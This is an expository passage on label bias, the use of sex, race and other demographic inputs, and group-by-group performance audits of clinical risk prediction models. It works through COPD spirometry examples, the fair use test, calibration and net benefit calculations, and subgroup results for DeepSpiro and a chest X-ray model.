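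| Example | True risk, men and women | Cases recorded, men and women | Model with sex | Model without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 12% and 8% | 100% and 100% | 12% and 8% | 10% for both |
| Missed diagnoses | 10% and 10% | 80% and 50% | 8% and 5% | 6.5% for both |

The harm in the missed-diagnoses example can become permanent. The clinic doesn't test the women, so it doesn't find the cases that their doctors missed. The next set of records again shows few women with the disease, and a model retrained on them again learns a rate of about 5% for women.

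The harmful model also scores better when judged by the records, where it is perfectly calibrated in both sexes and has an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the model that gives everyone the same risk. Both models have an AUROC of 0.50 when judged by who really has the disease.

Women are the underdiagnosed group here only for illustration, since the evidence on which sex doctors miss more often in COPD is mixed.

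### Why the training data cannot settle it

Label bias is an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. It is hard to detect because the recorded risk is the true risk multiplied by the share of cases that doctors record, and the records contain only the product. For example, recorded risks of 8% in men and 5% in women could be the true risks if doctors record every case. The true risk could also be 10% in both sexes if doctors record 80% of men's cases and 50% of women's. It could even be higher in women, at 12.5% against 10% in men, if doctors record 80% of men's cases and only 40% of women's.

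More data of the same kind would make the 8% and 5% estimates more precise but would not separate the two factors. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), relabelling some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative harmed model fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data.

A developer who includes sex is therefore making an assumption about the size of the true gap. When the two groups are equal in size, including sex lowers the average squared error against the true risks only if the true gap is more than half the recorded gap. In the missed-diagnoses example the recorded gap is 3 points, so sex helps only if men's true risk is more than 1.5 points above women's. The true gap there is zero, so including sex raises the average squared error from 12.25 to 14.5.

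Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved a more general result. If, among people who are alike on a model's other inputs, an extra input goes with higher recorded risk but lower true risk, adding it makes predictions of the true outcome worse, even though it makes predictions of the recorded outcome better. An input can also do harm without meeting this condition. If men's true risk were 1 point higher than women's in the example above, including sex would correctly mark men as higher-risk but still make the predictions worse.

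Their main illustration is policing. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from a more heavily policed district has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. A model that uses the district will still predict more arrests for that person, and a judge may take this to mean more crime. In a clinical version, a man and a woman each have two recorded flare-ups of lung disease. If doctors record men's flare-ups more readily, the woman has probably had more, but a model that uses sex will predict more recorded flare-ups for the man.

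The same paper tested the idea on health data, using a synthetic copy of records from an American programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. Such programmes often choose patients by predicted medical spending, which understates the needs of people with poor access to care. One model predicted spending from 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and a smaller one used only the 128 that describe current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. Because it left out past spending as well as demographics, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out demographics.

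### Evidence from outside the records

To separate true risk from differences in how often a disease is recorded, researchers need information that doesn't depend on a doctor suspecting it, most directly from a test given to everyone. UK Biobank measured every volunteer's blood at enrolment, and *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. The records contained no diagnosis or treatment for 19% of people with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 32% of those with poor kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia.

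The team then trained models to select people without a diagnosis for testing. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than models trained on the blood results. For diabetes, nearly all of the shortfall was among non-white participants. The model trained on records found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, and the model trained on blood results found 89%. However, the blood-result model selected 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing.

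The bias was sometimes in an unexpected direction. Doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white people and in the most deprived fifth of participants, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference. A developer who corrected for a guess about which group was under-recorded could have made the model worse.

A universal test can also be biased. Jeong and colleagues note that the blood marker for diabetes may be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, which would account for part of the extra cases.

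COPD researchers could do something similar, because most UK Biobank volunteers also did spirometry at their first visit. Among those with an FEV1/FVC ratio below the lower limit of normal, they could compare the shares of men and women who have COPD in their records. One session of spirometry does not confirm COPD, so the absolute shares would mean little, but a large difference between the sexes would be a warning.

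Outcomes that need no diagnosis, such as death from any cause, are another source. But most deaths have little to do with the lungs, and women outlive men for other reasons, so a difference in lung disease would show only faintly. Diagnoses made after the test date are a poor substitute. Among the anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted new diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at identifying people who were already anaemic.

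When not everyone has been tested, patterns in routine testing can help correct for differences in diagnosis between groups. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses how often each group gets tested and how advanced the disease is when doctors find it. The method assumes that patients move from no disease to an early stage and then a late one. It estimates each patient's unobserved stage between tests, and then how many cases doctors would have recorded if they had tested the less-tested group as often as the best-monitored one.

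In simulated data, an ordinary model predicted too few cases in the neglected group, with 1.34 times as many observed as expected. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02. In British kidney disease records, the neglected group was patients without diabetes, because those with diabetes had ten times the odds of a urine test in any six-month period. The ratio for patients without diabetes fell from 1.55 to 1.01, but the true number of cases in those records is unknown, so the 1.01 presumably relies on the method's own reconstruction.

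The method also assumes that the disease progresses at the same speed in every group. That may not hold for COPD, since women with the disease may lose lung function faster than men. Late diagnosis and fast progression both leave a group with worse lung function at diagnosis, so the method would attribute some of the effect of fast progression to late diagnosis. It still outperformed the uncorrected model in a simulation in which the neglected group progressed faster.

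### The fair use test

Even with accurate labels, an input that improves a model overall can make it worse for some of the people who supply it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, proposed a test for this. They took the name "fair use" from copyright law, which sets out when someone may use another person's work without asking. Their test has two conditions, and every group has to meet both:

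- **Better than no input.** The model that uses the group attribute is at least as accurate for the group as a model trained without it.
- **Better than another group's input.** The model is at least as accurate for the group with its true attribute as it would be if the software recorded its members as belonging to any other group.

Let R(h) be the average error of model h on members of group g, h₀ the model without the attribute, and h_g the model with the attribute set to group g. The conditions for group g are R(h₀) − R(h_g) ≥ 0 and R(h_g′) − R(h_g) ≥ 0 for every other group g′. The error can be the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, a ranking measure based on AUROC, or calibration error, depending on how the clinic uses the model.

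The second condition matters most for inputs that patients report themselves. If a model's predictions for smokers are more accurate when they say they have never smoked, smokers have one more reason to answer falsely.

The test needs one extra model, trained without the attribute, and a set of patients whose data were not used to develop either model. With six groups, the first condition involves six comparisons and the second involves 30, so the paper recommends significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Anyone writing the code should check the direction of the hypotheses, because the printed formula has the opposite sign from the explanation beside it.

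The paper's opening example is a logistic regression that screens for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding sex and age group cut the model's overall error from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised it in two of the six groups.

| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age group | Error with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
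| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

These errors were measured on the training data, and the two increases amount to errors on one or two more men and about three more women. On held-out patients, adding sex and age group made the model 1.0 point worse overall and up to 9.6 points worse for one group. The evidence that the inputs failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence about which groups they harmed.

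### One adjustment per attribute

This happens because the regression adds one fixed amount to the score for being male and another for each age group, so being male changes the score by the same amount at every age. The model therefore cannot represent an effect of sex that differs between younger and older people.

The paper illustrates the problem with an example of 101 invented patients. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. Without sex and age, the best model predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. Adding sex and age reduces the best model's errors to 24, but all of them are on the young women, whom the simpler model classified correctly.

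When a model adds one amount for sex and one for age, the scores of young women and old men must add up to the same total as the scores of young men and old women. If the model correctly scores young men and old women above zero, meaning ill, and old men below zero, it must also score young women above zero.

A model may also need a different slope for FEV1 in each group. The same loss of FEV1 might raise the risk of admission more in smokers than in people who have never smoked, and adding a fixed amount for smoking would not capture that difference. Reference equations avoid this problem for sex by using separate formulas for males and females.

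When a demographic input harms a group, developers can respond in three ways. They can give each combination of attributes its own term, such as one for women over 60, instead of using separate terms for sex and age. They can train a separate model for each group, which cut the held-out error for sleep apnoea by 7.0 points overall but left one group 7.8 points worse off. Or they can keep several models and use whichever predicts best for each group.

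Suriyakumar and colleagues compared models with and without sex and race, and models trained on a single group, in 2,066 intensive care patients with kidney injury. The model that used sex and race was wrong about 55.5% of Black women, worse than a coin toss, and a model trained only on Black women cut that error by 33 percentage points. For Black men, the model without sex and race did better than the one with them. These gains are probably overstated, because the team seems to have chosen the best model for each group using the same patients on whom it reported the errors.

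No remedy worked on every dataset. The standard regression made predictions significantly worse for at least one group on four of the six clinical datasets, and violations also appeared with random forests and neural networks, which can learn interactions. Training a separate model for each group improved results on some datasets but worsened them on others, because small groups provide little training data. The paper recommends checking each model.

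The fair use test can give the wrong result when the labels are wrong. In the missed-diagnoses example, the model with sex meets both conditions for women when the records are the standard. It gives them a risk of 5%, which matches their recorded risk, while the model without sex is 1.5 points too high and entering them as men would be 3 points too high. Against their true risk of 10%, the model with sex is the least accurate option. It is 5 points too low, compared with 3.5 points for the model without sex and 2 points for entering the women as men. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not be valid when the label is a stand-in for the real outcome.

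### What happens when the input is left out

When the labels are doubtful, leaving out a demographic input may not prevent harm, because other inputs can take its place. Suppose the model in the missed-diagnoses example uses height (tall or short) but not sex, and that 90% of tall patients are men and 90% of short patients are women. It will learn a risk of 7.7% for tall patients and 5.3% for short ones. With the clinic's threshold at 6%, 90% of women still go untested, as do 10% of men.

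*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with models that detect disease in images. The researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative and gave the models no field for the group. When group membership was hard to predict from the images (an AUROC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models learned what the disease looks like from the other group's correct labels. When it was easy to predict, accuracy dropped for the mislabelled group. Lung tests can identify a healthy person's sex with an AUROC slightly above 0.9, so mislabelled cases in one sex could reduce a spirometry model's accuracy for that sex, even if the model has no field for sex.

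*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes*, a 2023 study of risk in pregnancy, suggests training with the input and then setting its effect to zero before use. In the height example, the model would attribute the whole difference to sex during training and give height no weight, so removing the effect of sex would give everyone about 6.5%. This method works only if the model keeps the effect of sex separate, which a neural network that takes a breathing curve as input does not. The method also removes real differences along with false ones.

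Where the groups' risks really differ, leaving out the demographic input worsens calibration. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compared diabetes models with and without race and ethnicity. The model without them put some Asian patients below the threshold for a blood test when their actual risk was above it, and recommended the test for some low-risk white patients. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison and explained why the diabetes label deserves some trust. The label combined a blood test given to survey participants with their answers about past diagnoses, so it didn't depend only on who had seen a doctor. The comparison is therefore close to a real-data version of the complete-records example, apart from the doubts about the blood marker.

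Another option is to keep the model and force its results to be equal across groups, but this also removes real differences. In lung cancer screening, the usual threshold is a risk of 2%. In one trial, 62% of white people, 74% of Black people and 35% of Asian people were above it. Coots, Linn and colleagues calculate that screening 62% of every group would require lowering the threshold to 1.2% for Asian people and raising it to 2.6% for Black people. Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would then miss a scan that was likely to benefit them.

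Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained models with a penalty for differences between groups' predictions, across 25 combinations of database, outcome and group attribute. Performance within the groups fell in almost all of them. They also warn that fairness measures can mislead when the recorded outcome is a biased proxy for the real one, so the drop in performance depends partly on which label the researchers used to score the models.

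### Arguments for and against

Most of the debate has been about race. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) argued that algorithms that adjust for race may direct attention and resources from minority patients to white ones. They urged doctors to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies each adjustment. Critics also object to how recording race affects the visit. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes finishing a careful visit and then having to enter in a heart-risk calculator whether the patient was "Black, White, or other".

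The economist Charles Manski replied in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that a risk estimate needs no causal mechanism, and that if race improves the prediction, it helps doctor and patient choose, whatever the reason. This holds in the complete-records example, where doctors can treat men without knowing why they fall ill more often. It fails in the missed-diagnoses example, where including sex improves the prediction of a diagnosis but worsens the prediction of disease. Developers therefore don't need a theory of what causes the disease, but they do need one of how cases get into the records. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) similarly proposes that a domain expert judge whether a difference between groups is real, in which case the model should use it, or comes from how doctors labelled the cases.

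*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) gives a different reason to include race, which is that sometimes the poor data are in an input rather than the label. In its study of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, mostly from community health centres in the American South, Black participants were more likely not to know their family history, a standard warning sign. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% in white participants and not at all in Black participants.

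A model without race must give family history one weight for everyone, which is too low for white participants and too high for Black ones. It also lowers the predicted risk too much when a Black participant reports no family history. The model with race could give each group its own weight. It raised the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening. Its predicted risks were also closer to the observed rates in both groups.

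However, ranking improved only slightly among Black participants, with AUROC rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Part of the race effect probably reflects screening, access to care and environment rather than unreliable family histories. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased, and that better data would be the real solution.

Smoking status, like family history, can be reported less reliably by some groups than others. In the Georgian survey, men's reports of not smoking were less reliable than women's, so they were less reassuring. A model can allow for this only if it has sex as an input and lets the effect of smoking status differ between men and women.

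How much a demographic input matters depends on the decision. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The models without race were badly calibrated for several groups, yet at least 95% of people would get the same recommendation either way. Most people whose recommendation changed were near the decision threshold, where treating and not treating are almost equally good.

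The complete-records example shows why. If treating a man who would otherwise fall ill is worth one unit, a threshold of 11% implies that each treatment subtracts 0.11 units. Treating all 1,000 men then adds 120 units and subtracts 110, a net gain of only 10. Across the three diseases, the gain from including race was at most 2 units per 10,000 people.

The gain from including a demographic input is larger when treatment is scarce, because the risk cutoff for treatment is then far above the level at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get heart drugs, including race would gain about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. Choosing inputs therefore requires more care when a spirometry model is used to ration clinic places than when it is used to prompt a conversation about a repeat test.

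These estimates are based on the assumption that the models with race are accurate, so they measure what is lost by omitting race when the labels are sound. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues note that including race could make the errors worse if the labels are biased. The estimates also exclude possible harms of using race, such as stigma or encouraging the belief that racial differences in health are innate.

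Sometimes researchers can replace the disputed input with a measurement closer to the cause. According to Coots, Linn and colleagues, the current equation for kidney function uses a second blood marker instead of race and is roughly calibrated across groups. The American Heart Association's new heart-risk equations leave out race and can use an index of neighbourhood deprivation. A spirometry model could use exposures such as cooking smoke in the same way, if the records included them.

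## Checking a model's performance group by group

The fair use test shows whether a group gains from a demographic input. A clinic about to adopt a model also needs to know how well it works for each group of patients, whether or not the model uses sex, age or smoking status. Overall figures can look good even when a model works poorly for a small group. If a model finds 80% of cases in most patients but only 40% in a group with one-twentieth of the cases, its overall sensitivity is still 78%.

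Checking a model's performance group by group requires data from patients who were not used in training, and a record of which groups each patient belongs to. A hospital that deletes sex or ethnicity from its files so that a model can't use them also can't check how well the model performs for those groups.

### Choosing the groups

For a spirometry model, the obvious groups are sex, age band, smoking status and height band, plus race or ethnicity where patients have reported it. It is best to write the list down before seeing any results, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one where the model appears to perform poorly by chance.

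The groups checked should include combinations of attributes, such as women who never smoked. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), a review of 63 measures, gives the example of an 80-year-old Black woman, whose disadvantage may not show in separate results for age, race and sex. But two sexes, four age bands and three smoking statuses make 24 groups, and adding four ethnic groups would make 96, many of them nearly empty. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine.

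A model can also perform poorly in groups that nobody thought to check. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), an algorithm that searches for patients for whom a model performs poorly found larger performance gaps than comparisons of predefined groups did. In chest imaging, such gaps may come from the direction of the X-ray beam, which changes how the image looks. In spirometry, they could come from the make of spirometer or the quality of the blow.

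### Fixing the decision first

Sensitivity, false positive rate and net benefit all depend on a decision threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this threshold should come from medical reasoning. If a clinic plans to invite patients at high risk of COPD for a repeat test, and would accept nine unnecessary tests to find one case, its threshold is 10%, because one in ten people at exactly that risk has the disease. Doctors from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same decision about surgery for ovarian tumours, so it makes sense to repeat the calculations over a range of thresholds.

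The common shortcut is to pick the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this rule sets the threshold at the prevalence. If the prevalence were about 12% in men and 3% in women, applying the rule to each sex separately would give thresholds of about 12% and 3%. A man and a woman with the same 8% risk would then get different advice for no medical reason.

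### What to calculate in each group

In this example, the model is tested on 1,000 men, 120 of whom have COPD, and 1,000 women, 30 of whom do. At the 10% threshold, it flags 280 men, of whom 84 have COPD, and 70 women, of whom 21 do. Its predicted risks add up to 120 cases in men and 40 in women. In the formulas, TP and FP are true and false positives, TN and FN are true and false negatives, N is the group size and t is the threshold.

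| Measure | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | cases / sum of predicted risks | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 22% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 30% | 30% |
| Net benefit | TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t) | 0.062 | 0.016 |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | the same, with everyone positive | 0.022 | −0.078 |

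An observed/expected ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk, here by a third in women. Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted according to the risk threshold. At this clinic's threshold, nine false positives offset one true positive. The model is worth using for a group only if its net benefit in that group is higher than that of flagging everyone and higher than zero, the net benefit of flagging nobody. This model meets both conditions for women and for men.

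Two further measures need each patient's predicted risk:

- **AUROC** = correctly ranked pairs / (cases × non-cases), with a tie counting as half a pair.
- **Calibration slope** = b in the logistic regression ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk and q the actual chance of the outcome.

A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for the people at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk. A slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. Predictions can also be too high in one range of risk and too low in another while the ratio and slope look fine, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot, which compares predicted and observed risk across the whole range. They consider the plot essential, along with the AUROC, net benefit and a chart of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome.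 An audit needs a separate calibration plot for each group.

### Doubling one group's risks

AUROC is the measure papers report most readily by group, and it can miss a gross error. Suppose eight women have predicted risks of 45%, 40%, 30%, 25%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the women at 45% and 25% turn out to have COPD. The risks add up to two cases, which matches the number observed. There are 12 ways to pair a woman with COPD and a woman without, and the model gives the woman with COPD the higher risk in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

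If every risk is doubled, the two women with COPD are at 90% and 50%, and the six healthy women are at 80%, 60%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 20%. Like the halving in the first section's example, this keeps the order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the model now predicts four cases instead of two. At a threshold of 35%, it flags four of the six healthy women instead of one.

The calibration slope may not reveal this error either. Doubling small risks adds about 0.69 to ln(p / (1 − p)) for each risk p, which shifts the intercept but hardly changes the slope. Only the observed/expected ratio, the intercept or the calibration plot shows the error clearly.

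If the model doubled only women's predicted risks, women would move up the ranking relative to men. This would change the AUROC for both sexes together but not the AUROC within either sex. Pfohl and colleagues therefore also measured how often a patient with the outcome in one group ranked above patients without it in other groups. Matos and colleagues think these cross-group measures have not been tested enough for clinical use, and recommend comparing ordinary AUROCs only alongside calibration.

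### How many patients a group needs

A model that finds 20 of the 25 cases in a group has a sensitivity of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.91. The figure comes from Wilson's formula, where s is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 250 cases the interval shrinks to 0.75–0.84. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases, so a group of several hundred people can still be too small. For example, in a test set made up of one-tenth of UK Biobank, only about 25 of the Black participants would have COPD.

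The simpler textbook interval, s ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n), is unreliable in small groups. If a model found all 25 cases in a group, this interval would have zero width, as if the sensitivity were certainly 100%, while Wilson's interval would run from 0.87 to 1. For AUROC, slope and net benefit, the usual method is the bootstrap, which draws patients at random from the group with replacement, recalculates the measure, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

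Comparing two groups takes even more data. An audit needs roughly 1,100 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.75. At a prevalence of 5.5%, that means about 20,000 people in each group. *KAISEN* (2026), a test bench for audits of clinical risk models, simulated a gap of the same size and found a 9% chance of detecting it with 500 people per group and a 73% chance with 8,000. The median group in the benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

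In practice the intervals can be so wide that they are almost uninformative. For the heart-scan models in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), the interval for balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 21 percentage points wide for white patients and 67 to 100 points wide for other groups. A finding of "no significant difference" from data like these shows only that the groups are small.

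### Why the measures conflict

In the worked example, the men and women have the same sensitivity and the same positive predictive value, yet the false positive rate is more than four times as high in men. This follows from the difference in prevalence. In a group of N people with prevalence p, the model finds sensitivity × p × N cases. If PPV is the share of flags that are correct, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the disease gives:

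False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

With a PPV of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.7, the false positive rate is 22% at a prevalence of 12% and 5% at a prevalence of 3%. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that prevalence, PPV and sensitivity determine the false positive rate of any yes-or-no classifier. Equalizing two of PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate across groups therefore makes the third unequal, unless the groups have the same prevalence or the model makes no false positives.

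If the clinic insisted on equal false positive rates and lowered the threshold for women until theirs also reached 22%, the model would flag about 216 healthy women. Even if the lower threshold caught all 30 cases, only 12% of the flagged women would have COPD, compared with 30% of the flagged men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example with prevalences of 50% and 30%. A threshold of 30% for the second group brought both false positive rates to about 27%, but people with the same risk, just above 30%, were then flagged in one group and not in the other.

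*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that risk scores without a threshold have the same problem. Let p be the prevalence of the disease in a group, a the average score of people with the disease and b the average score of people without it. A calibrated score must average p over the group, so p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which rearranges to b/(1 − a) = p/(1 − p). If a and b are the same in both groups, the prevalence must be too, unless the score is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0).

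According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), when prevalence differs between groups, removing all group information from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves features that can't predict the outcome at all.

### Choosing a criterion

No model can satisfy every criterion, so which one to prioritize depends on the decision the model supports. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and that calibration matters most for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) covers courts, where a false positive can keep someone in prison. The case for equal false positive rates is therefore stronger there than in a clinic where a false positive leads to an extra breathing test.

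For most spirometry risk models, this favours calibration within each group and one threshold for everyone, with sensitivity and false positive rate reported side by side. False positive rates will then usually differ wherever the disease is more common in one group. The gap should be explained, but forcing it to zero would do harm. Matos and colleagues similarly prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group over equal performance, since a developer can achieve equality by making the model worse for the group where it performs best. They advise against "equalised odds", a popular criterion that merges the two error rates, because the merged number is hard to interpret.

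Net benefit also needs care when groups differ in prevalence. The model's net benefit is 0.062 in men and 0.016 in women, but that doesn't make it unfair to women, since far fewer of them have a disease to find. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a version that allows for how badly off each group was to begin with:

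Subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

The first part, 1 − p, is the share of the group without the disease. λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a cure. With λ = 0.5, the men go from 0.880 without the model to 0.911 with it, and the women from 0.970 to 0.978, so the gap between them narrows.

The team tried this on a model that refers people at risk of diabetes to a lifestyle programme, using data from 477,558 UK Biobank participants. Without any programme, Asian participants scored 9,380 per 10,000 and white participants 9,801. The model with ethnicity as an input raised these scores to 9,435 and 9,808. The model without ethnicity gave Asian participants 32 fewer points because it underestimated their risk. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between the two groups, which would count as progress if the gap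 were the only criterion, but it did so by harming both groups with unnecessary referrals.

### DeepSpiro's results by group

Mei and colleagues published AUROCs by sex, smoking status and age for DeepSpiro, the FEV1/FVC ratio and Cosentino's curve-only network.

| Group | FEV1/FVC ratio | Cosentino's network | DeepSpiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.777 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| Men | 0.772 | 0.817 | 0.834 |
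| Women | 0.763 | 0.820 | 0.833 |
| Smokers | 0.777 | 0.822 | 0.827 |
| Non-smokers | 0.686 | 0.743 | 0.762 |
| Aged 18–44 | 0.696 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
| Aged 45–55 | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.802 |
| Aged 55 and over | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.821 |

DeepSpiro ranks men and women equally well and has the highest AUROC in every group, which Mei and colleagues take as evidence that it suits all of them. But it is clearly weaker in non-smokers and younger people. All three age bands and both smoking groups are below the overall AUROC of 0.833, because the overall figure also reflects how well the model ranks older people above younger ones and smokers above non-smokers, which is easier than ranking similar people within a group.

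DeepSpiro's weaker performance in non-smokers may not be due to a flaw in DeepSpiro, because the plain ratio's AUROC falls by more from smokers to non-smokers (0.092, against 0.065 for DeepSpiro). COPD may be harder to detect from a non-smoker's spirometry, or non-smokers' recorded diagnoses may be less reliable, for instance because doctors record COPD as asthma. The AUROCs can't distinguish between these explanations.

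The table has no confidence intervals or group sizes. The gap between men and women is far too small to matter in a test set of 69,608 people, but the result for the youngest band is harder to judge. In UK Biobank that band covers only ages 40 to 44, and the team found it too small to subdivide in a later analysis. If it contained 100 cases among 7,000 people, a standard approximation would give a confidence interval for its AUROC of about 0.71 to 0.82, which almost reaches the AUROC of the oldest band.

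The model also predicts higher risks for men than for women and for smokers than for non-smokers. The paper presents this as consistent with clinical knowledge and supports it with p-values. Those p-values show only that the predictions differ between the groups, not that the size of the difference is right. A model that doubled every man's predicted risk would pass the same check more easily, because the gap between men and women would be larger.

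The observed/expected ratio and a calibration plot are missing for each group, as are sensitivity, false positive rate and net benefit at a threshold that a clinic would use. Results for women who never smoked would be the most useful, because the model assigns low risks to women and to non-smokers. One threshold for everyone could therefore miss most of the cases in this group, even if the model ranked risk well within it.

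### A chest X-ray model with a fuller audit

*Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (Nashnoush, August 2026) reports a more thorough check of a model with a related task. The model estimates the FEV1/FVC ratio from a chest X-ray, for use where spirometry is scarce, and flags anyone whose estimate is below 0.70. The data came from 3,537 adults at one hospital network in Ontario who had both tests within 30 days. The test set held 708 patients with 3,273 examinations, about half of them showing obstruction on spirometry. Overall sensitivity was 0.70 and specificity was 0.72.

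The team checked performance by sex, six age bands and ethnicity. The hospital had no record of ethnicity, so the team matched surnames to American census lists and assigned each patient the most probable category. This is a weak substitute for recorded ethnicity, in Canada or elsewhere. Many surnames are common among both Black and white people, and "Asian" covers people with origins from Pakistan to Japan. Wrong assignments mix the groups together, which usually makes real differences between them look smaller.

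| Group | Examinations | With obstruction | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,690 | 43% | 0.65 (0.59–0.71) | 0.72 |
| Men | 1,583 | 57% | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) | 0.71 |
| White | 2,054 | 60% | 0.75 (0.70–0.79) | 0.67 |
| Asian | 616 | 31% | 0.43 (0.29–0.56) | 0.81 |
| Black | 107 | 48% | 0.82 (0.52–1.00) | 0.82 |
| Aged 18–44 | 303 | 18% | 0.30 (0.15–0.46) | 0.92 |
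| Aged 65–74 | 924 | 58% | 0.76 (0.69–0.82) | 0.60 |
| Over 85 | 264 | 63% | 0.65 (0.49–0.87) | 0.49 |

The bootstrap resampled patients rather than examinations, since several X-rays of one person are not independent evidence. Of 54 comparisons, 13 were significant after correction for multiple testing, including the low sensitivity in Asian patients and in people under 55. The team also tested for equivalence, defined as a difference reliably within 0.05 either way, and no pair of groups met that criterion. The difference in sensitivity between men and women had a p-value of 0.052, so the audit neither confirmed nor ruled out a gap.

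Low sensitivity with high specificity can have two causes. The model may rank a group's patients as well as it ranks those in other groups but place too many of them on the healthy side of the cutoff, or it may rank them badly. The paper reports no AUROC by group, but the published sensitivity and specificity allow a rough guess. If the model's estimates are normally distributed with equal spread in patients with and without obstruction, the AUROC is about 0.73 at ages 18–44 and 0.75 at 65–74, which suggests that the cutoff is the main problem for the young. For Asian patients it is about 0.69, against 0.78 for white patients, so moving the cutoff would probably not be enough. The lowest value is 0.60, in people over 85, although that group showed no significant difference on any measure.

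The audit includes a decision curve for all patients together but doesn't report net benefit by group. Among Asian patients, the published rates imply about 82 correct flags and 81 false ones. If a clinic considered a missed case and a false alarm equally bad, those flags would have a net benefit of about zero. If it would accept four unnecessary spirometry tests to find one case, testing every Asian patient would have a higher net benefit than following the flags (0.14 against 0.10). The same is true for white patients, because obstruction is so common among people whose doctors order both tests.

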